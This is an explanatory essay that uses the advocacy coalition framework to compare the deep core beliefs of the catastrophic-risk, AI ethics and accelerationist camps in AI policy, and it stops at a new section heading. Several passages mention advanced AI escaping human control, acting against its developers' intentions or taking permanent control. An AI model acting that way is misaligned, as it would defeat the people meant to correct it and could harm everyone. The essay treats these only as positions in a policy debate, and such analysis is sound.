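# Deep core beliefs that divide the catastrophic-risk, AI ethics and accelerationist camps in AI policy

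## What is a deep core belief, and who are the three camps?

Governments, companies and campaigners have argued for about a decade over how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI), and observers usually sort the participants into three camps. The catastrophic-risk camp fears above all that advanced AI could kill or disempower much or all of humanity. The AI ethics camp prioritizes the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few corporations. The accelerationist camp, whose best-known label is "e/acc", holds that faster AI development does the most good and that most restraint does harm.

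The camps disagree about particular bills, but their members also seem to disagree about much older questions, such as how far to trust markets, whose suffering matters most and who deserves a hearing. Political scientists use the term deep core beliefs for general convictions about values, human nature or government that a person applies across most policy fields. Such a belief shapes the same person's views on schools, drugs and taxes as well as on AI, and it rarely changes. Whether the camps differ in their deep core beliefs matters because new evidence about AI can settle a dispute about facts but will do little to settle one about what government is for.

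### The advocacy coalition framework

The term "deep core belief" comes from the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), a theory of policy-making that the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing in the 1980s. They wanted to explain "wicked" problems, in which goals clash, the technical facts are disputed and several levels of government have a say. Their early cases came from American energy and environmental policy. Other scholars had applied the framework to taxation, drugs, sport and domestic violence by the time Sabatier and Weible (2007) set out a revised version in *Theories of the Policy Process*. More recently, Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) gathered eleven new case studies and proposals for adapting it further in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*.

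The basic unit of analysis is the policy subsystem, meaning the people and organisations who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. The standard example is water policy in California. Modern policy is so complicated that people have to specialise to have much influence, so the same people meet repeatedly. A subsystem includes legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and sometimes judges. Sabatier and Weible advise identifying its boundaries by looking at the institutions that structure contact between participants. In the United States, car pollution is a separate subsystem from air pollution in general because it has its own title in the Clean Air Act, large dedicated units in the federal and Californian agencies, and a distinct research community.

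Within a subsystem, people look for allies, and those who share policy core beliefs (basic positions on the whole of that policy field) and coordinate to a non-trivial degree form an advocacy coalition. People who think alike about AI but never coordinate are not a coalition. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt call coordination strong when allies draw up and carry out plans together, and weak when they only exchange information or adjust their behaviour to a shared goal. They report that subsystems regularly contain between one and five coalitions. The political scientist Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework gave too little reason to expect like-minded people to coordinate at all, and later researchers responded by mapping who works with whom.

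Sabatier and Weible sort each participant's beliefs into three tiers. The broadest, the deep core, covers assumptions about human nature, how to rank fundamental values such as liberty and equality, how much priority to give different groups' welfare, the proper roles of government and markets, and who should take part in government decisions. The political left and right are positions at this level. The list does not include technology or the place of human beings among other possible minds. A belief about either can therefore count as deep core only if it is one of the "very general normative and ontological assumptions" they place in this tier, meaning assumptions about what is good and what exists.

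Policy core beliefs apply the deep core to an entire subsystem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith counted eleven components, including how serious the field's problems are and what causes them, how much authority the state should have in the field, and what roles experts, officials and the public should play. Some policy core beliefs are preferences about one large proposal that has divided the subsystem for years, such as drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Sabatier and Weible suspect that these preferences "might be the stickiest glue" in a coalition.

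Secondary beliefs are narrower than the subsystem and concern the detailed rules or budget of one programme, or how severe a problem is in one place. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, people who disagree about whether to develop or preserve the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

Of the three tiers, secondary beliefs change most easily, because a narrow claim takes less evidence to overturn and fewer people have to accept the result. Sabatier and Weible think it "exceedingly unlikely" that members of a coalition will give up policy core beliefs voluntarily. Those beliefs change, if at all, after a shock such as a recession, a change of government or a disaster. In a recession, for example, a coalition that favours regulation may reconsider the cost of strict controls. Deep core beliefs are the most stable, and Sabatier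 and Weible trace them largely to childhood socialisation. They cite no study for that claim, so it is best read as an assumption of the framework. The evidence on the lower tiers also doesn't fit the theory neatly. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results on whether coalitions keep their members over time, and they cite one study in which opponents learned from each other about policy core beliefs as well as secondary ones.

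A person's view of a particular field does not always follow from their deep core, and Sabatier and Weible say the match between the tiers is not always one to one. In their example, some American conservatives prefer market solutions in general but accept much more government intervention in water pollution than they would elsewhere, because they recognise that a factory can dump waste into a river at other people's expense. That belief about pollution makes an exception reasonable without changing their deep core.

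The framework also holds that people interpret information through their existing beliefs, so members of opposing coalitions can read the same report, draw opposite lessons and trust each other less afterwards. People also remember defeats better than victories. Sabatier and Weible argue that these two tendencies together produce the devil shift, in which people come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. This intensifies the conflict, because people who overestimate their opponents also overestimate the harm of losing, and so have more reason to work closely with allies and less reason to talk to the other side.

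The devil shift might explain some of the considerable ill feeling in AI policy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's leave at OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Contempt alone does not establish a devil shift. Someone would also have to compare each camp's beliefs about its opponents' power and motives with their actual power and motives, because some accusations of undue influence may be accurate.

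### Sorting the beliefs behind one demand

People who want advanced AI models to need a government licence before release usually hold several beliefs that support this demand, and these beliefs belong to different tiers. A deep core belief must, by definition, apply across policy fields, so it helps to ask whether a belief would also shape the person's view of nuclear power or medicine. The table applies this test to a set of beliefs that a supporter of licensing might hold.

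| Belief | Would it shape a view of nuclear power or medicine? | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may expose strangers to a risk of death for private gain | Yes, it bears on reactors and on untested drugs | Deep core |
| The state should step in where profit and public safety conflict | Yes | Deep core |
| People not yet born count as much as people alive today | Yes, it bears on nuclear waste | Deep core |
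| Advanced AI could escape human control and cause mass death | No | Policy core |
| The state should license advanced AI | No | Policy core |
| AI will surpass human experts in most work within a few years | No | Policy core at most |
| The duty should begin at a certain amount of computing power used in training | No | Secondary |
| The regulator should answer an application within ninety days | No | Secondary |

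A person's expected date for human-level AI is not a deep core belief, although people in the AI debate often treat it as the mark of a camp. Somebody who moves that date from 2060 to 2030 has no reason to think differently about reactors or vaccines. The forecast matters because it informs a judgement about how serious the problem is, and in the framework, such judgements are policy core beliefs. Two people can share every deep core belief in the table and still disagree about the licence if one expects dangerous systems soon and the other does not expect them at all.

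As in the water pollution example, a libertarian may distrust regulators in nearly every field and still want a licence for advanced AI, because they think no market can price the loss of everyone. Two camps can also share an objection while holding opposite views about the state. A licence costs money, which burdens small firms most, and accelerationists object to safety rules partly because established companies could use them to shut out rivals. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay that sides openly with the AI ethics camp, makes almost the same complaint about the rules that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were then asking for. It proposes stronger limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI developer, neither of which an accelerationist would want.

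Some beliefs are hard to classify even with this test. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI researcher Barnett is wary of pushing for more AI regulation because Barnett reads history as showing that societies regulate most technologies too heavily. Barnett finds it hard to name even one that is clearly under-regulated. This belief passes the test because it covers every technology. But Barnett presents it as a base rate, a claim about how often something has happened, and counter-examples can challenge such a claim in a way they can't challenge a ranking of liberty above equality. A deep core belief must therefore be broad, but breadth is not enough, and it also matters how the holder responds to contrary evidence. Someone who explains away every under-regulated technology a critic finds is treating the base rate as a principle.

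A company may also ask for licences only because they suit its business, not because of any deep belief. ACF researchers have argued for decades about how much material interest explains, and one early study, on offshore oil leasing, found that it mattered more among economic organisations than among groups with an ideological purpose. A company's position on an AI bill is therefore weaker evidence of deep core beliefs than a campaigner's.

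### The catastrophic-risk camp

The catastrophic-risk camp grew out of enthusiasm for AI. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, begins the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would remove the biological and political limits on human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. In 1998 he declared that humanity should reach the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence exceeds our own, as fast as possible. A few years later he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent. He found no answer that satisfied him and eventually became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development. The online forum LessWrong formed around his writing.

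A second source was effective altruism, a movement that began among Oxford philosophers and tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its early money went to people in extreme poverty. Its leading thinkers then came to give more weight to the welfare of future people, and human extinction, which would cut off all future lives, became a higher priority for them. Sabatier and Weible list whose welfare has priority as a deep core question, so it bears on the claim about childhood that a group of adults seems to have revised its answer through argument. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made advanced AI an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it, by Justen's figures. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that the same funder supports.

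The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are typical organisations. In 2023, the first called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and the second published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The camp's demands range from research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) to binding regulation, strict controls on chip exports and a complete halt. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarises the camp's recurring argument that a superintelligent system would act too fast and too cleverly for anyone to beat it afterwards, so governments must prevent the danger rather than wait to react.

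The catastrophic-risk camp is most sharply divided over Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 after losing trust in OpenAI's attention to safety. Some people around Open Philanthropy see a cautious company at the frontier as the best hope for setting standards and raising the alarm. Many around Yudkowsky think Anthropic is hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. Since 2023 the camp has grown well beyond these two circles. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have publicly supported it, and its concerns now include job loss and the concentration of power in AI companies, which brings it closer to the ethics camp than its origins would suggest.

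### The AI ethics camp

The AI ethics camp formed in the mid-2010s out of research on fairness and bias at universities and technology companies. Justen credits 2016 work on racial bias in facial recognition and in American courts' sentencing tools with helping to spur it. Google's 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, became the camp's formative grievance. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions* says the company dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. Other leading figures are Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The field has an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and research bodies such as the AI Now Institute.

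The essay also notes that many of the AI ethics camp's leaders are women, people of colour or L.G.B.T.Q., and suggests that first-hand experience of harm from algorithms often motivates them. They point to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay, while the catastrophic-risk camp imagines enslavement by machines. They want companies to be transparent about how they build their systems, people to be protected from discrimination and surveillance, and regulators to address present harm first. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on their ideas, and Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues introduced "model cards", short documents that describe an AI model's uses and limits.

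Justen argues that this camp has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, whose complaints also include water and energy use, copyright and damage to critical thinking. Justen calls this opposition "Bluesky AI", after the social network, but it is an outsider's label that few of the researchers it covers would choose. Justen also says that people in this group tend to dislike AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do, and that the typical safety advocate is fond of technology in general and happy to ride in a driverless taxi. This contrast matters for deep core beliefs.

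The ethics and catastrophic-risk camps began separately, among people asking different questions. Journalists often describe the hostility between them as a schism, but the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rejects the word as ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop republished. Bender is right, because a schism divides a group that was once united.

### The accelerationist camp

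Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in late 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism. The pseudonymous account BasedBeffJezos gave it a philosophy that drew on physics, arguing that civilisation should follow the "will of the universe" by capturing more free energy and growing without limit. More practical versions spread through Silicon Valley, above all in venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Justen, the camp worries about governments using AI rules to gain Orwellian powers, large companies using talk of safety to capture regulators, and cures and discoveries being lost to delay.

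Fewer people have used the e/acc label since its peak in 2024. Justen thinks its spirit passed to a group Justen calls the Tech Right. These are technology investors and executives who moved towards Donald Trump, including Andreessen and David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI. The camp's typical organisations are venture capital firms and their political allies. They want light regulation in general, but their main demand has been preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different ones.

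People can favor faster AI development without identifying as e/acc. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, argued in 2023 that the answer to society's challenges was to accelerate technology. The people who run the leading AI companies have often argued for both speed and caution. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction while leading the company that had done most to start the race.

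### People who fit no camp

Many influential people fall outside all three camps. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", transformative in the way that electricity was, and reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions. Justen does not count them as a tribe because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for the idea. Many academic computer scientists doubt that human-level AI is near but have no common programme. Officials and commentators who care chiefly about competition with China are even harder to classify, since almost everyone in Washington says that America must beat China and then draws the conclusion they already favoured. For example, safety advocates want to deny China chips, while the Tech Right wants to sell them so that the world depends on American technology.

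The populist wing of Trump's movement, whose loudest voice is Steve Bannon, is the hardest group to place in one of the three camps. Like the ethics camp, it distrusts large technology companies, but its stated concerns are jobs, children, the traditional family and religion. Its deep core beliefs about equality and social justice are about as far from the ethics camp's as any in American politics.

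### Where the three-camp picture comes from

The division into three comes from journalism and from how people in the field describe it, and their accounts differ. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions* names "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The doomsayers and reformers correspond to the catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps, but the warriors argue in terms of national security and competition, some from conviction and others for money. No faction is called accelerationist. Justen, writing about two years later, treats accelerationists as a separate tribe and leaves out the security-minded because they lack a common position. The number of camps depends partly on the year and partly on who is counting, and both accounts come from people with some stake in the argument.

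Scholars who have applied the ACF to AI divide people differently. In a conference paper on American policy under President Biden, Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author identified two coalitions. The libertarian "innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. They credit the innovation side with keeping regulation limited. This division would presumably put many people from the catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps in the same coalition, despite their differences. It is compatible with the popular picture because it groups people by what they want the state to do about AI, which is a policy core question, while the popular picture groups them by what they fear.

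In *What Survives Legalisation* (2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake analysed 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations sent to the European Commission during its 2020 consultation on AI. Lake wrote rules to pick out the sentences that expressed a policy belief, about nine per cent of the sentences in an average paper, and then grouped the papers by the themes they stressed. Five of the six resulting clusters had a central theme: rights, technical governance, innovation and competitiveness, industry's concern with workable compliance, or medical and sectoral safety. The sixth mixed several themes, with none dominant.

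The clusters mixed different types of organisation. Non-governmental organisations supplied about 43.5 per cent of the papers in the rights cluster, but businesses and academic institutions supplied roughly 14.5 per cent each. The technical governance cluster, the largest, included companies, universities, campaigners and public bodies. The rights cluster also had the highest share of deep core statements, while statements in most of the other clusters were mainly at the level of the policy core. If this pattern is general, deep convictions are much more visible in some parts of the AI debate than in others.

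Lake chose the number of clusters in advance (five gave almost the same structure as six). The clusters are not yet coalitions by the framework's own definition, because Lake states that they show similar emphases in writing, with no evidence that the members coordinated. The method also could not easily have found a catastrophic-risk camp. The themes Lake looked for include innovation, rights, transparency, oversight and the burden of regulation, and none of the main ones is specifically about the loss of human control over advanced AI. The papers also date from more than two years before ChatGPT brought that fear into ordinary politics.

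The ACF is difficult to apply to AI policy because the field is young. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed the framework to explain change over a decade or more, and Weible, Crawford and colleagues acknowledge in *Deep Core Advocacy Coalitions* that most of its theory is based on mature subsystems, where coalitions are already in conflict. AI policy has not been mature for most of its short history. In *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*, Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) studied 130 responses to a White House request for comment in 2021 and 2022 on technologies such as facial recognition. They treat AI biometrics as a "nascent" subsystem, one without established coalitions or a settled place to make decisions.

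Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff reached a similar view of the American states between 2019 and 2022 in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI had no subsystem of its own, and the parties had few cues about it. Sponsors could therefore attach a bill to whichever existing field would meet it with the least resistance, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping", and they often won support from both parties. Compromise has since become harder, as lobbying has become better coordinated and mild early measures have given way to fights over stronger ones.

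The camps are best thought of as loose groupings of opinion from which coalitions may be forming, and the final divisions could still be unexpected. When Mitchell described the lobbying over a federal AI law in April 2026, the accelerationists' main opponent was a "child-first tech coalition", rather than either of the other two camps under its own name.

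## Do the camps disagree about whether technology does good?

The catastrophic-risk camp began among technology enthusiasts, and most of its members still like technology in general. It is therefore misleading to call the accelerationists optimists about technology and everyone else pessimists. "Optimism about technology" combines three beliefs that people can hold separately. The first is that new technology does good by default, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to make the case for doing so. The second is that society can steer technology by choosing which kinds to develop and correcting the results. The third is that AI in particular will become very powerful.

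### What techno-optimism means

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology has a "key role" in bringing this about. He means technology as a whole, since hope about one gadget is a much less interesting position. The stance ranges from the strong view that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and technology is enough to make this happen, to the weak view that good might prevail by a small margin and technology is an important part of the reason.

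Danaher rejects a simpler definition of an optimist as someone who merely thinks that technology makes things better. Giving everyone an extra ice cream each week would improve a miserable future, but it would give nobody grounds for optimism. In a reply, Königs explains that Danaher's optimist believes technology makes the world good as well as better. Danaher's definition may suit a study of optimism, but policy disputes are usually about the simpler claim. A legislator deciding whether to allow a new AI system must judge whether it will improve matters, but doesn't have to decide whether the world is good overall.

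Danaher also distinguishes optimism from determinism, the view that at least some technological development is beyond human control. Some optimists are determinists who expect technology to save people from their own failings. Danaher thinks strong forms of optimism are indefensible, mainly because nobody can predict technology far enough ahead. He defends a modest form, in which technology can help the good prevail if people choose the right goals and build institutions to pursue them.

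The belief that AI will be very powerful is a forecast about one technology, so it is not a deep core belief. Nor is it a kind of optimism, since people who expect AI to kill everyone hold it too. Beliefs about whether technology is beneficial by default, and about steering it, can be deep core beliefs because they apply to every technology. The table gives each camp's typical position.

| Camp | Does new technology do good by default? | Can society steer it? | Will AI be very powerful? |
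|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Yes, including AI | People can speed it up, but governments cannot direct it well | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk | Usually, but not advanced AI | Yes, but with advanced AI only before a disaster | Yes, perhaps within years |
| AI ethics | No, it depends on who builds it and for whom | Yes, and the public should have more say | Many doubt it |

No two camps agree on every belief in the table. Accelerationists and the catastrophic-risk camp both expect powerful AI and like most technology, but they disagree about whether society should steer it. The catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps agree that society should, but disagree about nearly everything else in the table.

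### The accelerationist case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He reasons that populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. As support, he lists old problems and the inventions that addressed them, such as the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

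This is good evidence that technology has done enormous good on average. Andreessen makes the stronger claim that more technology can solve every material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". The words "or by technology" make the belief very hard to refute, because any harm a critic names becomes one more problem for a new invention to solve. Somebody who reasons this way is applying a principle rather than estimating how often technology has turned out well, so the belief qualifies as deep core.

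Danaher would object that inventions alone can't justify optimism, since people can also invent nuclear bombs. A society needs some way to select the ideas that benefit people, and no existing method does so directly. Markets select what is profitable, for example, and democracies select what a majority prefers. Andreessen trusts markets to make the selection because he thinks buyers and sellers know things that no central planner can.

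AI is the most important case for Andreessen, who calls it a "universal problem solver". If someone delays AI that would have cured a disease, he counts the resulting deaths as "a form of murder". The harm from delay is real, and people who want to slow AI down should address it. But Andreessen assumes that AI developed at full speed would do no comparable harm, which the catastrophic-risk camp disputes. He also treats failing to provide a cure as equivalent to killing the patient, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

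Andreessen says his enemies are ideas, not bad people. His list of them includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management", all of which he sees as names for a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". He therefore treats fear of extinction and work on algorithmic discrimination as the same error. He is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, and blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power. His list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which the AI ethics camp opposes too. He attributes his opponents' views to resentment, bitterness and rage, which resembles the devil shift, at least in what it assumes about their motives.

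The founders of effective accelerationism looked for a deeper foundation in physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's name to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the founders start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and converts it to entropy. In their account, life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it faster by finding patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states do it on a larger scale, and capitalism moves resources towards whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. They conclude that people should help this process along.

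The founders base their case against regulation on evolutionary biology. According to a theorem by Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. The founders argue that regulation makes organisations more alike and so slows a society's adaptation. They admit to having "faith" that the process will find good uses for a new technology without direction from above.

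A commenter below the post identified the main weakness, which is that what nature tends to do does not establish what anyone ought to do. The commenter imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will feed the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but the patient has no reason to accept the conclusion. The appeal to Fisher's theorem also has a gap, because selection improves a population by removing its less fit members and leaving the others to reproduce, which cannot happen if an event kills everyone.

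Only some accelerationists are determinists. Andreessen ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is open and that people are responsible for it, while the e/acc founders want to follow the "will of the universe". But they all believe that technology will turn out worse with central direction than without it.

### Why the catastrophic-risk camp makes an exception of AI

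Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp would accept most of Andreessen's history. In Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that he became a technology journalist because the subject fascinated him. He "reluctantly" came to see AI systems as strange creatures that people have no chance of coping with unless they recognise them for what they are.

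*The technology bucket error*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the exception by supposing that advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of bringing abundance. Someone could accept those odds, keep believing that technology is generally good, and still find the risk far too high, because the stakes are enormous and reversing course would be harder than with most other technologies.

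This argument depends mostly on the point about reversal. Societies dealt with smog, acid rain and the damaged ozone layer after the harm had been visible for years, and they could learn from their mistakes because they survived them. If an AI system killed humanity or took permanent control, nobody could try again. A long record of successful repairs is therefore weak evidence about a failure that can't be repaired. The catastrophic-risk camp treats "technology does good" as a rule of thumb that a strong enough reason can override, whereas Andreessen treats it as a principle. They would differ on this even if they agreed about every technology except AI.

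The exception still needs evidence that the disaster is reasonably likely, because a critic could imagine an irreversible catastrophe from almost any powerful invention. Danaher argues that if nobody has reliable probabilities for the distant future, confident pessimism is as unwarranted as confident optimism. That counts against those who regard doom as nearly certain, but it doesn't refute the many members of the catastrophic-risk camp who would act on a 10 per cent risk.

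### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, tried to combine the two outlooks in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Michael Nielsen (2023) quotes at length and discusses in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Buterin thinks that technology has massive benefits and that delaying it by even a decade is extremely harmful. But he also thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies, because it is a new type of mind that could surpass humans and might, at worst, cause their extinction.

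Buterin's answer is "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He thinks people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, and he doesn't expect the profit motive to select them. His model is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He favours defence partly because it requires less central authority. AI and modern surveillance could let a political elite of 500 people control a country, so he distrusts any plan that gives a small group extreme power to save everybody else.

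Nielsen provides some support for steering by pointing out that people have given up asbestos, CFCs and DDT, even though enormously profitable industries depended on them. These cases count against accelerationists who think restraint always fails. They are less reassuring about advanced AI, because each restriction came after the harm.

Buterin has since considered much stronger measures. In January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, he proposed starting with liability rules and, if those were not enough, adding a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale hardware. The chips in the most powerful AI computers would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The proposal fits awkwardly with a philosophy of decentralisation, although dividing the authority among several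 bodies reduces the conflict a little. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against AI Arms Race* reports that in February 2026 he was still arguing against a sprint towards human-level AI and in favour of systems that people can run privately on their own devices.

### The AI ethics critique of solutions and hype

The AI ethics camp rejects the default assumption that technology does good. Its members ask who builds a technology, who is harmed by it and whether the people affected had any choice. Nielsen is friendly to Buterin but makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, e/acc and d/acc. Nielsen sees all three as versions of technocratic capitalism and argues that technology can still be something done to people even when they benefit from it. Nielsen adds that some of the biggest advances in history, such as voting and civil rights, were social ideas rather than machines. Andreessen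 wants to remedy poverty by inventing more abundance. An ethics critic can reply that some people are poor because of how a society distributes what it already has, which no invention will change by itself.

The camp's other main argument concerns hype. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made it in *The AI Con* (2025), whose subtitle, *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, also expresses a belief that people can steer technology. Bender (2026) later argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to funders, so Bender considers it a marketing term from the start. People now use it for software that predicts protein structures,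 plays chess, recommends products, matches faces or produces text, and for systems that supposedly detect criminals from photographs. Using one name for all of these suggests that a single technology can do them all.

Critics of hype often target both other camps. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha (2026) responded in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about rogue minds and utopian promises are equally misleading, because both distract the public and lawmakers from existing systems.

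### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to none of the camps, share this dislike of hype but expect AI to transform society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" to describe it, to forecast its future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can control without drastic measures.

They expect the transformation to take decades, because after a method is invented, somebody has to build a useful product with it and organisations have to change the way they work. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics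 for the condition. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. They think a disaster depends on how much power people give AI systems, and that organisations will hand over important decisions only after a system has been reliable in less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could establish whether it is. They also don't assume that technology does good by default. They expect inequality, job losses and surveillance to follow from the ordinary behaviour of people and companies, and this view places them near the AI ethics camp.

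The essay has critics on both sides. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, rejects even the word "normal". The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that the economic effects will be slow but is more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. Part of this objection is sound, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to reorganise. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the theory holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance if AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate.

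### Does the hype argument survive capable AI?

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The single prompt Google had advertised ran to many thousands of lines. Simple operating systems are a common undergraduate project, so the agents had plenty of public code to imitate. The reviewers still saw the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

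The hype argument fails wherever it depends on AI being weak. One general-purpose model can now translate, transcribe speech and generate text and images, which Bender lists as the work of unrelated technologies. Such models also write software and prove new theorems. By late 2026, critics could no longer credibly dismiss warnings about powerful AI by saying that AI could do little beyond imitate human writing. They can still doubt that AI will escape human control, but they now need an argument about control to support that doubt.

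Thompson observed in May 2026 that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The evidence did not yet support either the promises or the warnings of an immediate upheaval in work.

Much of the ethics camp's case never depended on AI being weak. A photograph of a face will not show whether the person is a criminal, however good language models become, and a company that sells a system claiming to detect this as "AI" benefits from the reputation of better systems. Google's description of its prompt was misleading even though the agents did the work. Some of the camp's concerns also grow as the technology improves, since a more accurate surveillance system is more useful to an abusive government, and an employer gains more power over staff whom a machine can actually replace. A member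 of the AI ethics camp could therefore completely change their mind about how capable AI is without giving up any deep core belief about technology.

### The policies these beliefs pull apart

Beliefs about whether technology does good by default affect who has to prove their case before a new AI system goes on sale. Accelerationists put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, so they oppose approval before release and support preemption of state laws. The catastrophic-risk camp puts it on developers of the most advanced systems. A July 2026 report, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), called for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Its proposals would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and by Andreessen's reasoning each added year would cause deaths.

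The AI ethics camp also puts the burden of proof on developers, but wants them to show that a system does not discriminate, that it respects the people subject to it, and sometimes that anyone needs it. Slowing frontier development does not help a person whom an existing facial recognition system has already misidentified.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most restrictions on what AI companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that no single failure is disastrous. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary", and so in need of stronger justification, when it addresses harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A pause on training advanced AI would meet at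 least the first two conditions.

The conflict is sharpest over open models, which anybody can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor think wide access prevents a few companies from accumulating too much power and helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If the catastrophic-risk camp is right, wide access could also mean releasing a system that nobody can control or recall. Limiting advanced AI to a few supervised companies would reduce that danger but concentrate power in the way the AI ethics camp fears. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a compromise would work, because measures that protect against one danger can make the other worse.

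## Do they disagree about markets and states?

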